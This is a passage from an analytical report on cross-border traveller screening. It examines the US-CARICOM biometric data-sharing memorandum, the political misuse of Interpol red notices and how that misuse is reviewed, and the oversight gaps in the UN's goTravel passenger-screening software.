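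With a database of that size, Guatemala would not need IDENT as its main store. It could keep its own records and send only selected searches to the United States, or it could copy everything. The contractor's statement shows that the systems are connected but not how much data passes between them, and the rules for these exchanges are not public.

### One screening agency for the Caribbean

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of mostly small states, has a shared security agency called CARICOM IMPACS. The agency's Joint Regional Communications Centre in Barbados helps process advance passenger information (API) for the region, according to Biometric Update's *US, CARICOM establish regional biometric data-sharing partnership*. A separate centre in Trinidad and Tobago handles intelligence. Because they share these centres, the small states don't each have to pay to build their own.

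It is harder to find out how the centre in Barbados matches travellers. It could compare the names, birth dates and document numbers in API with a watchlist, but neither the agency's announcement of its new agreement with Washington nor the press coverage explains whose lists it uses, how closely a name must match, or who has to act on a hit. IMPACS says it supports national police and border agencies, which suggests that officers in the country of arrival decide whether to question or refuse someone. If so, a threshold chosen in Barbados produces hits for several countries, and what happens to a flagged traveller depends on the law that applies where they land.

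On 10 July 2026, IMPACS and DHS signed a memorandum that adds biometric sharing. It provides for exchanging biometric and biographical data and covers all CARICOM member states and associate members (CARICOM IMPACS, 2026). The DHS announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *DHS Signs Memorandum Of Cooperation Strengthening Border Security And Immigration Vetting* (2026), describes automated searches to help screen and investigate people who may pose security or immigration risks to either side. The memorandum is the department's first biometric-sharing arrangement with a group of countries, and both parties aimed to have it working by the end of 2026.

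Five of the states covered (Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Lucia) grant citizenship to foreigners who make a qualifying investment or payment. The US government argues that buyers can use their new passports to conceal their identity or avoid travel restrictions, and it has restricted visas for nationals of countries with such programmes. The memorandum lets the five states use shared data to check applicants before granting citizenship. The states may hope better checks will persuade the US government to relax its visa restrictions, but DHS said the memorandum leaves American visa powers unchanged.

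The announcements omit many important terms. As Biometric Update notes, the two parties did not identify the types of biometrics, the American databases involved or the retention period. They also did not explain how anyone would audit searches, correct records or challenge a false match. It is therefore unclear whether DHS will keep fingerprints that match nothing, as its 2022 assessment allows. Belize belongs to CARICOM and already has its own memorandum with DHS. If the CARICOM text and that memorandum set different limits, officials will need to know which one applies.

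### How much control the receiving government has

Supporters can argue that these systems respect sovereignty because the receiving government chooses whom to look for and how to respond to a match. They can also argue that a poor country might otherwise have no working system, although the Security Council has required one since 2017. The evidence of local control is strongest for GTAS, because outsiders can read its code. For ATS-Global, it rests largely on CBP's description of its own product. One country's decision to stop using PISCES is some evidence that host governments keep practical control, though that country soon came under pressure to start again.

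Local control does not necessarily protect travellers, because software that follows the host government's list will also flag any critics the government puts on it. Kenya has used PISCES since the early 2000s. In 2015 its government put two human rights organisations on its terrorism list, and more recently it charged 37 people arrested at anti-government protests with acts of terrorism, according to Statewatch. There is no evidence that PISCES flagged any of them.

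Critics reply that a government can write its own rules and still adopt American priorities. The sample rules in the U.S. Customs and Border Protection slides show how. One selects males aged 16 to 45 who hold a particular passport and have previously travelled to chosen countries. Another replaces the passport criterion with a check on whether the origin of the traveller's first and last names fits the country where the journey began. The analyst fills in the countries, and the slides don't show that any partner has used these rules. But people learning a new system tend to start from the examples they are given, and from these they learn to sort travellers by sex, age and apparent origin. Copying the rules could put German police in conflict with the constitutional court's 2006 ruling.

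American advisers also influence how governments build their lists. The U.S. Department of State's *Watchlisting Assistance and Support Program* (2021) helps partners organise their agencies around a single national terrorist watchlist, as the United States has done since 2003. Advisers were working in more than ten countries by 2022. In 2019 Nathan Sales, then the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, said that the 2017 Security Council resolution "internationalizes" American policies and practices. His remark is good evidence of what American officials wanted, but it does not show that every partner adopted the same standard for listing someone.

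The argument about data formats is weaker for air travel than for ships. GTAS reads standard international API and PNR messages, which other suppliers' systems can also use. For ships, CBP says there is no international standard for passenger and crew data and describes a push to adopt the American format.

American influence is greatest when the hit comes from an American database. The partner government is legally free to ignore the hit, but it has little basis for doing so without the evidence behind the record, and it may worry about the consequences if the Americans turn out to be right.

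A government negotiating a biometric partnership could protect its travellers considerably by refusing to let DHS keep fingerprints that match no existing record. The 2022 assessment leaves that decision to the agreement between the two countries. Governments without their own database may have the most reason to ask for this limit, but they need somewhere to store their records, which may make it especially hard for them to insist on it.

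## Interpol notices and the ban on political cases

The United States designs the screening systems it gives to other governments, whereas Interpol belongs to all of its 196 member countries. Some of these countries jail critics to whom others give asylum. Members use Interpol to send each other requests for arrest, but its constitution bans political cases. That ban is a common floor, a limit in a shared system that no participating state may lower.

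Police and border officers use a simple automated search to check a traveller's details against Interpol's databases, and a hit on a wanted person means that a country is seeking that person. National authorities make the accusations, and lawyers and police officers at Interpol review them with the help of software that flags requests likely to break the rules.

### From a national warrant to a foreign airport

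A red notice starts with an arrest warrant or court order in one country. That country's National Central Bureau, the office that handles its Interpol business, sends a request to the General Secretariat, Interpol's permanent staff in Lyon. If the request passes review, the staff publish the notice to every member. According to INTERPOL's *Red Notices*, the notice identifies the person, describes the alleged crime and includes a request for police to locate and provisionally arrest them while the requesting country seeks extradition or similar legal action.

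A diffusion can serve the same purpose, but the national bureau sends it directly to the countries it chooses. According to INTERPOL's *Compliance and review*, members cannot see a red notice until reviewers have approved it, whereas a diffusion for a wanted person reaches recipients by email at once, with a warning that the review is not finished. If the reviewers reject it, they ask the recipients to update their national databases.

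Interpol cannot order anyone's arrest. Each state decides under its own law what legal effect a red notice has, because a state that had to act on every notice would be enforcing the criminal law of 195 others. Many member states treat a red notice as a valid request for provisional arrest, according to INTERPOL (2025). American police may not arrest someone on a red notice alone, although the New Lines Institute (2025) describes how misused notices still affect people through the US police and legal systems. A traveller can therefore be jailed at one airport because of a notice that has no effect at another.

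The rules also bar red notices for some offences on which members' laws conflict, such as adultery, homosexual acts and prostitution, and for most private disputes. Members can keep such laws without agreeing about them, but they cannot use red notices to enforce them abroad.

### How Interpol decides what is political

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution bans activities "of a political, military, religious or racial character". Many crimes are partly political, so reviewers use the predominance test, which Interpol's General Assembly took from extradition law in 1951. Interpol's *Repository of Practice* (2024), a guide to its decisions, describes two kinds of political offence. A pure political offence, such as treason or espionage, harms only the state, and Interpol normally refuses to help with it. A relative political offence also contains an ordinary crime, and reviewers must judge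 whether the political or the ordinary element predominates.

Interpol's reviewers examine the alleged facts rather than relying on the name of the charge. In one of the guide's examples, a country wants someone for "undermining State security", but the facts describe the bombing of a religious site that killed civilians. Interpol would usually accept the request, because the seriousness of the crime outweighs the motive. In another, the charge is "causing mass riots" and the suspect leads an opposition group that joined demonstrations after a disputed election. Interpol would usually refuse that request. Reviewers also consider which country is asking, the risk to Interpol's neutrality and whether another member objects.

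A government's objection can strongly affect how Interpol treats a request. Bosnian officials sought a red notice for Milorad Dodik, the former separatist leader, whom a court wanted for allegedly attacking the constitutional order. Serbia protested, and its interior minister's office then said Interpol had found the request incompatible with Article 3, according to Red Notice Law Journal's *Bosnia, INTERPOL and Politically Motivated Red Notices* (2026). That account comes from the government that objected. Dissidents without a friendly government can't rely on this kind of protest.

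Interpol's General Assembly has narrowed the ban over time. It set guidelines for terrorism cases in 1984, allowed cooperation on war crimes and genocide in 1994, and endorsed cooperation on charges of belonging to a terrorist organisation in 2004. Because members have no common definition of terrorism, the 2004 change gave governments more room to present opponents as criminals.

Tajikistan accused a man named Mustafa of involvement with the Islamic State group, and he spent forty days in prison. Interpol's complaints body later found no precise information to support the accusation, and found that his father's support for an Islamic political party gave the case a political or religious context, according to Disclose's *Interpol turning blind eye to persecution by Tajik dictatorship*.

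Another weakness of the predominance test is that Interpol does not weigh evidence or decide guilt. This is reasonable for an office that hears no witnesses, but it means an invented fraud charge can pass as ordinary crime if the paperwork is coherent. A government that wants to catch a critic therefore has a better chance if it accuses him of embezzlement rather than treason.

### Who checks the requests

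Interpol created the Notices and Diffusions Task Force in 2016 to review requests. Its staff can search open sources, ask the requesting bureau for more court papers, or ask another country why it refused an extradition. If they reject a request under Article 3, or under the human rights clause in Article 2, the requesting country may no longer use Interpol's channels for that case. The country's own warrant remains valid, and it can still approach other governments directly.

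The task force has a heavy workload. *Reform on Paper*, a post on the defence barristers' blog Red Notice Monitor, puts the task force at 45 people. Interpol issued a record 15,548 red notices in 2024, or about 345 per person, and the task force must also review diffusions and older notices.

Interpol will not process a country's request against a recognised refugee who fled that country, and its General Assembly adopted a resolution on this policy in 2017. In testimony to a US commission, Min (2019) counted this among several improvements, along with stricter review before publication and an overhaul of the complaints body.

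That body is the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, which has seven members and is independent of the General Secretariat. Anyone can ask it, free of charge, whether Interpol holds data on them and apply to have the data corrected or deleted. Its decisions bind Interpol. The Commission has four months to answer a request for access and nine months to decide on a deletion, but the International Bar Association article *2024 INTERPOL Repository of Practice* notes that applicants sometimes wait years. Applicants cannot demand the other side's evidence, cross-examine anyone or appeal, but they can ask the Commission to reconsider if new information emerges.

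### The arrest of Hakeem al-Araibi

Hakeem al-Araibi, a former footballer for Bahrain's national team, fled to Australia in 2014. He said police in Bahrain had tortured him. A Bahraini court sentenced him in his absence to ten years in prison for vandalising a police station, although he had played in a televised match around the time of the attack. Australia recognised him as a refugee in 2017.

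In November 2018 Interpol published a red notice for al-Araibi at Bahrain's request. Later that month he and his wife flew to Bangkok for their honeymoon. Australia's Interpol bureau, which is part of the federal police, told the Thai authorities that he was coming, and they detained him when he landed. Interpol cancelled the notice within days because he was a refugee. But by then Bahrain was seeking his extradition directly, and the Thai government said it could not reverse proceedings that had begun. He spent about eleven weeks in detention before Bahrain dropped its request in February 2019, after an international campaign.

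The predominance test was unlikely to help al-Araibi, since damaging a police station is formally an ordinary crime. The refugee policy was the check that failed. Bahrain should not have made the request, and the task force approved it even though a press search could have revealed that he had publicly criticised a member of Bahrain's ruling family in 2016.

Australia was best placed to prevent the arrest, because it had granted him protection and held the record. Its border agency matched him to the notice, but officials later admitted to the Australian Senate that an officer had failed to tell the police about his protection visa. Thailand could also have let him go when he arrived or after Interpol cancelled the notice. But Thailand has not joined the UN refugee convention, so Australia's decision to protect him had no direct force in a Thai court.

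The refugee policy works only if someone tells Interpol who the refugees are. States keep this information confidential, partly to protect refugees from the governments they fled, so the task force has no complete list to check. A refugee can warn the Commission before any notice is issued. ECBA (2026), a set of reform proposals by European defence lawyers, covers these pre-emptive requests among other subjects.

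### Counting notices, refusals and complaints

The 2025 totals for notices and diffusions, which include notices that are not red, come from EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026). The 2024 count of red notices comes from Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*. NGM's *Deleted or cancelled Interpol notices and diffusions in 2024* breaks down the refusals, and Estlund Law's *Lyon, France* gives the number of requests to the Commission. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes* gives the number of successful complainants.

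| Measure | Year | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Notices issued | 2025 | 27,525 |
| Diffusions issued | 2025 | 30,015 |
| Red notices issued | 2024 | 15,548 |
| Red notices and diffusions refused or cancelled by the task force | 2024 | 2,462 |
| – under Article 3 (political, military, religious or racial) | 2024 | 194 |
| – under Article 2 (human rights) | 2024 | 111 |
| – for other reasons | 2024 | 2,157 |
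| Admissible requests to the Commission | 2024 | 2,586 |
| Complainants who had their files removed | 2024 | at least 322 |

The task force refused or cancelled 54% more requests in 2024 than in 2023. Governments may have sent more bad requests, or reviewers may have caught more of them. The 2,462 decisions cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate, because some of them cancelled notices from earlier years. Most of the decisions had nothing to do with politics, and many requests fail because they lack required information.

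Dividing 322 by 2,586 would also not give a success rate for complaints, because many people who write to the Commission only want to know whether Interpol holds data on them, and some cases run into the following year. More importantly, few people know they are listed. Interpol publishes fewer than 10% of the roughly 86,000 red notices in circulation, so many people learn of theirs when an officer stops them.

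The share of Russia's Interpol entries that break the rules is very uncertain. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* reports that Russia had 4,817 red notices and 5,240 wanted-person diffusions in circulation in September 2024, more than any other country. That year the Commission reviewed 194 complaints about Russian files and found close to half of them in breach of the rules. The files found in breach equal only about 1% of Russia's entries. As with complaints about the US watchlist, the people who complain are probably not typical, so the true share of improper entries could be well below half. It could also be far above 1%, since most of the entries have never faced a complaint.

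### Misuse that came to light in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 Disclose, a French investigative outlet, and the BBC published findings from thousands of leaked Interpol documents. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Interpol had announced that staff in Lyon would check all Russian notices and diffusions before they went out. But it continued to approve about 90% of Russia's requests, according to Red Notice Monitor's account of the BBC's findings. The checks did lead Interpol to block 14 Russian requests in early 2024, including seven against judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin.

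Igor Pestrikov's case is more typical of the political cases that get through. He was a major shareholder in a Russian magnesium company that the state wanted to nationalise. Russia accused him of helping to misappropriate funds, and he fled to France. Russia then sent a diffusion to selected countries. The Commission took seven months to remove it, finding that the Russian police had supplied "formulaic" information and that the case was mostly political. By then he had been unable to leave France for nearly two years.

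Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 11 incidents in 2025 in which governments used red notices or diffusions to pursue people abroad for political reasons. It can only count cases that become public. In one incident, Kenya detained the Sudanese opposition politician Yassir Arman at Nairobi airport and released him within a day, after recognising that the notice was political. Two Salvadoran lawyers, Ivania Cruz and Rudy Joya, faced extradition proceedings in Spain before Interpol revoked the notices against them. Kenya's judgement limited the harm to Arman, but travellers cannot rely on every country to recognise a political notice.

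Governments can also switch to channels with weaker checks. In August 2024 police at the Albanian-Greek border stopped Veronika Tsepkalo, a Belarusian opposition figure, because Belarus had listed her car as stolen. Interpol later removed 83 Belarusian vehicles from its database. In 2023 Russia's Interpol bureau messaged German and Armenian police directly to ask for information about Armen Aramyan, without mentioning that he was a journalist in exile.

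National bureaus send each other tens of millions of direct messages a year, and Interpol does not normally record them in its databases. In November 2024 the General Assembly restricted the General Secretariat's access to these messages, and a year later it restricted the Commission's. As EJIL: Talk! explains, neither body may now read messages that the secretariat did not receive unless it has permission or learns of a possible breach. A government that loses a red notice under Article 3 remains barred from using Interpol to pursue the same person. But if it does so by direct message, Interpol will probably find out only if a recipient reports it.

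### Interpol's reply and the proposals for reform

Interpol responds that nearly all notices concern ordinary crime. In 2021 it refused 483 of 23,716 wanted-person alerts, about 2%, and it told Euronews (2023) that an extremely small share of red notice requests were non-compliant. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) reports that, after the leak, Interpol said some accusations reflected a misunderstanding of its system or contained factual errors.

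Interpol may well be right about the great majority of notices, but the refusal rate measures only what reviewers catch. If 1% of the 86,000 red notices in circulation were political, 860 people would risk arrest wherever they travelled. These cases would not be spread evenly across countries, so the rate for one government could be very high even if the global average were low.

Much of the debate about reform is over how to treat the governments responsible. Freedom House wants more money for the review bodies, closer scrutiny of known offenders and less presumption that governments act in good faith. Interpol can already supervise a national bureau or suspend its right to send requests. Magri, Bromund and Grossman (2026), in *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL*, report that Interpol seldom names the countries subject to these "corrective measures". They describe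 one unnamed country where 30 to 40% of notices broke the rules over six months, many of them targeting activists and critics. Under supervision, that rate fell to zero within two years.

Interpol presents the measures as guidance for members, not punishment. Keeping them secret may make a government more willing to cooperate, and the unnamed country's improvement is some evidence that quiet pressure works. But secrecy also means that a judge in an extradition case can't learn that the requesting country has a record of abuse. Magri and colleagues propose a public register of every country under such measures, which would treat all members alike. The register would not cover a government that escapes the measures. Leaked memos show that Turkey had escaped them by April 2025, although Interpol staff thought that its share of non-compliant files was higher than most countries'.

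According to Disclose's *Moldovan affair*, French authorities are prosecuting Vitalie Pirlog, a former chairman of the Commission, Interpol's complaints body, over an alleged scheme to remove wanted people from Interpol's files in return for bribes. He is presumed innocent. In July 2026 Interpol invited civil society groups to contribute to a review of the Commission's statute (INTERPOL's *Call for contributions from Civil Society* (2026)).

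### Immunity and what remains for the person listed

A person wrongly listed usually cannot sue Interpol. Its headquarters agreement with France gives it immunity from most legal proceedings there, and the United States and some other countries grant it similar protection. In 2022 a US federal appeals court held that Interpol was immune from a suit by Oussama El Omari, an American seeking damages because it had refused to delete a red notice requested by the United Arab Emirates.

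In November 2025 eleven members signed a new agreement to extend this protection. The agreement makes data that members share confidential and "inviolable", according to INTERPOL's *Privileges and Immunities*. *The Need to Reject Interpol’s Privileges and Immunities Agreement* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026) argues that the agreement will make it easier for autocratic governments to persecute people who have fled abroad.

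There is a good argument for some immunity, because without it a court in any member country could order Interpol to delete or keep a notice, and the courts of an abusive government could try to overrule the task force. But the argument is weaker if the injured person has no other remedy. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights held that an important factor in judging an international organisation's immunity is whether people have a reasonable alternative way to protect their rights. For someone in Interpol's files, that alternative is the Commission.

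The Commission can have data deleted, but this does not undo an arrest. Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian theatre director, spent 35 days in an Italian jail and two months under house arrest because of a Russian diffusion that Interpol later removed as political. Someone arrested this way can challenge the detention in the arresting country's courts and possibly claim compensation, but those courts can hold only their own country's officials responsible. If a government pursues someone through direct messages, the Commission may have no file to delete.

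## goTravel, the United Nations passenger-screening software

goTravel is a program that the United Nations gives to governments for screening air passengers. It matches travellers against watchlists and applies screening rules that officials write by hand, and it contains no learned model. Interpol can refuse a government's request for a red notice, but the UN never sees the lists and rules that governments put into goTravel, so it has no chance to refuse them. Its influence comes almost entirely before delivery, when it assesses a government, helps it draft a law and obtains its promise to respect human rights.

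### From Dutch software to a UN programme

The Netherlands developed the software as the Travel Information Portal and donated it to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism in September 2018. On 7 May 2019 the Secretary-General launched the Countering Terrorist Travel Programme, through which the office offers the software to other states. The Security Council had by then obliged every state to collect passenger data, but many could not. Central Asia, much of the Middle East and almost all of Africa still had no system for it in 2023, according to Ní Aoláin.

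The office runs the programme with Interpol, the International Civil Aviation Organization and several other bodies. The UN's human rights office and its refugee agency were not among the partners named at the launch, and Ní Aoláin understood that neither had a substantial part in developing the programme.

Besides the software, a government can get help drafting legislation, setting up a Passenger Information Unit and connecting to airlines. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism works with 91 states, 69 of which receive the full range of help, according to its *Countering Terrorist Travel Programme*. In October 2023 only Norway and Botswana ran the software, with 65 more states in line. By December 2025 Georgia, Luxembourg, Moldova, Mongolia and the Philippines had joined them, according to the office's *goTravel FAQ*. Algeria, Argentina, Sierra Leone and Switzerland were joining, and at least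 15 other countries were preparing to. The seven live systems processed more than 63 million passenger records in the first nine months of 2025.

The software takes a few hours to install, but putting the law, staff and airline connections in place takes years. Mongolia's parliament passed its passenger-data law in January 2023, the Passenger Information Unit opened that December, and goTravel went fully live in January 2025, according to HSToday's *Mongolia Uses UN Passenger Data System to Identify Smuggling, Drug Trafficking*. As the title suggests, Mongolia also uses this counter-terrorism programme to look for ordinary criminals, a use the Security Council has encouraged since 2019.

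Ní Aoláin expected goTravel to become the international default because it was nearly free and many countries had no other system. That has not happened yet. goTravel has seven users, a small share of the roughly 60 states that were already screening both passport and booking data in 2024.

### What the software does and who runs it

goTravel processes API and PNR for flights both into and out of a country. Officials create watchlists in goTravel or import them, and the software can also query lists held elsewhere. It comes with a connection to Interpol's databases, which each country can choose to switch on. A political red notice that slips past Interpol's reviewers could therefore alert a national unit hours before the person lands.

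Officials can also write rules that look for patterns in the data, such as particular routes or a phone number that several passengers share. An official has to assess every hit, and the software does not decide what happens to a traveller.

goTravel applies a few limits in every country. It filters out sensitive booking data such as dietary preferences, so an official cannot write a rule that selects everyone who ordered a halal meal. Users must give a reason for each watchlist and rule they create, and the software logs every action. The filter is a useful minimum protection, but a weak one, because officials can still use nationality as a proxy for religion. It is also hard for outsiders to check. Anyone can read the code of the American program GTAS. The UN office says goTravel is built on open-source tools, but that does not mean goTravel's own code is public.

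Each government installs goTravel in its own data centre or private cloud, and its own staff apply the UN's quarterly updates. The UN office says it has never needed to enter a live system. If something breaks, the government can send the UN only the logs or data that relate to the fault.

A licence agreement lasts five years. Governments that sign after 1 January 2026 pay between $50,000 and $350,000 a year for support, depending on the size of their economy. All but those in the top band get the first year free. In 2023 the free period was two years.

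The rules on keeping data have also changed. In 2023 goTravel stored records for five years by default and masked names, contact details and payment details after six months. Masking is weaker than deletion, since a national unit can reverse it and an analyst may be able to identify someone by comparing the masked record with other data. The UN office now describes retention as fully configurable, with automatic deletion at the end of whatever period national law sets. National law already took precedence in 2023, so the change affects who controls retention less than it affects the default, which matters when a new unit has no policy of its own.

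Germany, which runs its own passenger-data system, has moved far from the five-year model. In 2024 it deleted about 497 million records after six months and kept only about 314,000 in masked form, according to a government answer to parliament (Bundestag, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland*, 2025).

The UN's plans for AI have become more cautious. When Ní Aoláin wrote, the office expected future versions to use machine learning to identify people who were not yet under suspicion. It now says that AI features are not available and "might be engineered in the next generation", under supervision and with a human acting on the results. It adds that national units cannot depend on black-box models when fundamental rights are at stake. The office has not ruled out learned models, although the EU Court of Justice has done so for PNR screening.

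goTravel currently handles advance passenger information (API) only in batches, but the group of governments that use it has prioritized a module for interactive API. Because the software covers departures as well as arrivals, a government could use the module to stop its critics from boarding flights out of the country.

It could also stop people who are fleeing. Ní Aoláin points out that an asylum seeker's booking may look suspicious for innocent reasons: the ticket was bought with money from abroad, the documents are inconsistent, or the route doesn't fit the person's family ties. The traveller could explain this to an officer on arrival, but explaining it before departure may be dangerous because the people listening may work for the government the traveller is trying to escape.

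### What Ní Aoláin found in 2023

Ní Aoláin objected mainly that the UN was distributing a powerful surveillance tool with no way to learn how governments used it. Each national unit writes its own risk criteria and has no duty to report them to the UN. If a unit wrote a rule to flag anyone who shares a booking with a known journalist, the UN would not know about it.

Passenger data goes straight from the airline to the national authorities. No UN agency has access to it, so the UN cannot tell whether those authorities delete records on time. Nothing in the software stops them from passing the records to another country.

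Recipient governments sign agreements with the UN, but Ní Aoláin argued that these were neither legally binding nor enforceable. Consultants who evaluated the programme for the UN in March 2023 had already acknowledged that the programme "naturally" could not enforce a state's commitments, and that political change or an economic downturn might affect whether the state kept them.

The UN office now describes the licence agreement as legally binding. This may be correct, but it answers only part of the objection, because the UN has given up the access it would need to discover a breach.

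The agreements matter most for governments likely to break them. Ní Aoláin named several of the states in line for the software in 2023: Azerbaijan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Mali, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Tajikistan and Vietnam. UN human rights bodies had raised concerns about torture, arbitrary detention or the suppression of dissent in these countries, and Sudan's government was under a Security Council arms embargo. She concluded that the UN either had not examined their records rigorously or had given the results too little weight.

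The UN has a rule for such cases. Its Human Rights Due Diligence Policy, published in 2013, applies when a UN body supports national security forces, including border agencies. Before giving support, the UN body must consider:

- whether the recipient has complied with human rights, humanitarian and refugee law;
- whether it has held violators accountable;
- whether it has taken adequate steps to prevent violations from happening again;
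- how giving or refusing support would affect the UN's influence over it;
- whether the UN could effectively monitor how the recipient uses the support;
- how likely the recipient is, in light of all this, to commit grave violations anyway.

If there are substantial grounds for believing that the risk of grave violations is real, the UN body may not go ahead.

The office accepts that the policy covers goTravel. But according to Ní Aoláin, its assessments were mostly conversations with the government concerned, often by video call. Officials also answered a questionnaire about their laws and technical readiness. She could not establish whether anyone checked the answers, and found no sign that the UN sought information directly from local civil society. The UN's human rights office sometimes briefed the programme on a country's record but took no part in negotiations or any later supervision.

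The item on monitoring is a particular problem for goTravel. Under the policy, the UN is meant to weigh its ability to monitor its support before giving it, but the design it chose for goTravel leaves it almost unable to monitor anything. An honest assessment would count that against every recipient, and most heavily against those with the worst records.

### Why a remote shutdown is hard to design

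Ní Aoláin considered whether the software could contain what she called a "kill switch". This would let a UN agency or another outside body identify and block requests for passenger data that looked like misuse, such as a request about a dissident or a dissident's relative. goTravel has no such function, which did not surprise her. Someone would have to specify which signs show that a traveller is at risk from the government making the request, and how great the risk must be before the software blocks it.

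Besides a choice of signs, the switch would need information about who the dissidents are in order to recognise them, and a list of them inside software that their own government hosts would help that government find them. Interpol's refugee policy has a milder version of this problem. The outside body would also have to inspect requests as they happened, which would give it access to travel data that the UN says it has no mandate to see. Because improper requests are presumably rare among millions of legitimate ones, the switch would have the same low base rate as terrorist screening and would block many proper searches.

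A cruder switch could turn off a country's whole system. This is technically easier, since software can be made to stop working unless its supplier renews a key. But it would also end the search for people who really are dangerous, and the UN would disable software that helps a state meet a duty the Security Council imposed. Governments might refuse software that the UN could turn off and buy a commercial product instead.

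In 2023 the programme had no obvious procedure even for withdrawing support from a government that abused the system. The only condition Ní Aoláin could find for keeping goTravel after the free period was paying the fee. The UN could presumably stop sending updates, but a copy in a national data centre would keep running without them.

### The German 0.1% figure

One of Ní Aoláin's arguments about accuracy is unsound. She wrote that the German government put the success rate of profiling at 0.1%, and that 99.9% of air travellers, about 170 million people a year, therefore underwent "enhanced border screening" unnecessarily.

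Her source is Moini (2020), *Against Mass Surveillance of Air Passengers*, a post about lawsuits that a German civil rights group was bringing against the EU's passenger-data rules. Moini says the 99.9% had sensitive data processed unnecessarily, but does not mention enhanced screening for them. Moini also says some people within the 0.1% would be false positives, so 0.1% appears to be the share of all passengers the system was expected to flag. The other 99.9% would not be flagged and had the least reason to expect extra questions at the border.

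The conclusion also would not follow if 0.1% were the share of hits that turned out to be correct. That would mean 999 hits in 1,000 were wrong, which would be a serious failing, but it would not show how many travellers got a hit.

Germany's figures for 2024, from the government's answer to the Bundestag, give a better idea of the scale, although the system counts frequent flyers more than once.

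| Stage | Number | Share of passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers whose data the system processed | 153,701,804 | 100% |
| Cases from matches with police databases | 207,409 | 0.135% |
| Cases from pattern rules | 6,831 | 0.004% |
| Cases that officers confirmed and passed on | 89,982 | 0.059% |
| People stopped who matched a police alert | 10,426 | 0.007% |
| People arrested | 1,525 | 0.001% |

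The system flagged about one passenger in 700, and officers dismissed more than half of those cases after checking them by hand. Many of the confirmed cases involved objects the police were looking for, not people. Pattern rules, which worried Ní Aoláin most, flagged about one passenger in 22,500. The government gave only a combined total for confirmed cases, so these figures do not show how often the pattern rules were right.

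None of this refutes her wider argument. Collecting data on 154 million passengers to arrest 1,525 people is a large intrusion on privacy for the result, and it is fair to ask whether it is justified. Her complaint that, as far as she knew, nobody had formally reviewed goTravel's accuracy also stands. The closest figure the UN office gives is that 99% of passengers need no manual check. Taken literally, this would allow a hit rate about seven times Germany's, though the office may only have meant a round number.

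### The UN's reply

The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism describes the UN's safeguards in an undated web page, *goTravel*, subtitled "A Human Rights - Centred Approach". According to the page, the UN consults a government about its institutions, laws and data protection, then draws up a roadmap that includes human rights safeguards. The government must then sign an agreement to follow the roadmap and to comply with human rights, refugee and humanitarian law.

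UN advisers next help draft the passenger-data law and the terms of reference for the national unit. While the law goes through the legislature, the government prepares a privacy impact assessment with UN guidance. The government can install the software only after completing the earlier milestones, and the system goes live only once the law has passed.

After that, the UN relies on the country's own institutions. It trains each unit's data protection officer to review the logged reasons, hits and requests, and a national oversight authority can also audit these records. Travellers can ask the unit to erase their data through a feature called the Public Access Window, although the unit presumably decides whether to agree.

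These measures should do some good. A government that wants to follow the law but has never run such a system will probably write a better statute with the UN's help. Logs can reveal that an officer looked up a former spouse. The measures are much less useful when the government itself misuses the system, because it appoints the data protection officer, keeps the logs and decides what counts as a valid reason for a search. If national law calls an opposition party a terrorist organisation, a search for its members will look proper in the log.

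The list of countries using goTravel gives the UN some support. None of the eleven states that Ní Aoláin named was running the software in December 2025, and none was among the four then joining. The vetting may have held them back, but they may equally have been slow to pass laws or connect their airlines, or have lost interest. An example of a government that the UN turned down over human rights would be stronger evidence, but the UN's account of its process gives none.

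### Privacy International's report and what has changed since

In December 2024 the campaign group Privacy International published *Travellers' surveillance*, a briefing on the programme based on public information and the group's own research. The group sent the UN office a draft before publication. The briefing reached much the same conclusion as Ní Aoláin, who had asked the UN to pause the roll-out and hold an independent human rights review.

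Privacy International said the UN should resume only after it shows publicly that it can monitor how governments use goTravel and has an effective way to withdraw the software after reports of abuse. The group also asked the UN to assess human rights risks before giving any assistance, consult local civil society, and publish the model laws it recommends to governments, a privacy policy for the software and an up-to-date list of recipients.

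Privacy International wants the UN to develop the capacity to monitor how the software is used, but Ní Aoláin doubted that permanent monitoring would suit UN agencies, given their size, resources and expertise. She put more emphasis on redesigning the software and making eligibility depend on a robust review. Her doubt seems right about passenger data, because a UN office that could read the travel records of dozens of countries would create a new surveillance risk.

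The UN did not pause the rollout of goTravel. The Manila Bulletin's *PH gets access to UN's real time passenger data system* (2025) reported that the Philippines launched the software on 20 March 2025. Two weeks earlier, a Privacy International employee had warned in Opinio Juris' *Travellers' Surveillance* (2025) that the programme was growing in reach and scope. The UN office has since published the names of the countries that are live or joining, which partly meets the request for an updated list, but it does not name the 15 or more that are preparing. Its statements on AI and retention are also more careful than they were in 2023. It has announced no change on the two conditions that mattered most to Privacy International. It still presents its lack of access to passenger data as a safeguard, and it describes no procedure for taking the software back.

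### Whether vetting can replace control after delivery

The great advantage of vetting is that it happens before the UN hands over the software, when the UN has the most bargaining power. A government that wants goTravel may pass a better law to get it. Once the software is running in the government's own data centre, the UN has little left to withhold.

But the UN has to vet a government before officials have made the most important choices. The harm to a traveller comes from local configuration, meaning the watchlists, rules and settings that each state chooses. Officials write most of these after the system goes live and can change them at any time. The government itself can also change, and answers to a questionnaire before a coup give no assurance about the officers who take over. Mali was in line for goTravel in 2023, although a military coup had recently removed its government.

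The programme also gives the UN no reliable way to find out if a government it approved goes on to track its critics, so the UN can't learn from such mistakes to improve later assessments. Vetting can keep the software from governments whose records are already bad, but it cannot replace control over what a government does after it is approved.

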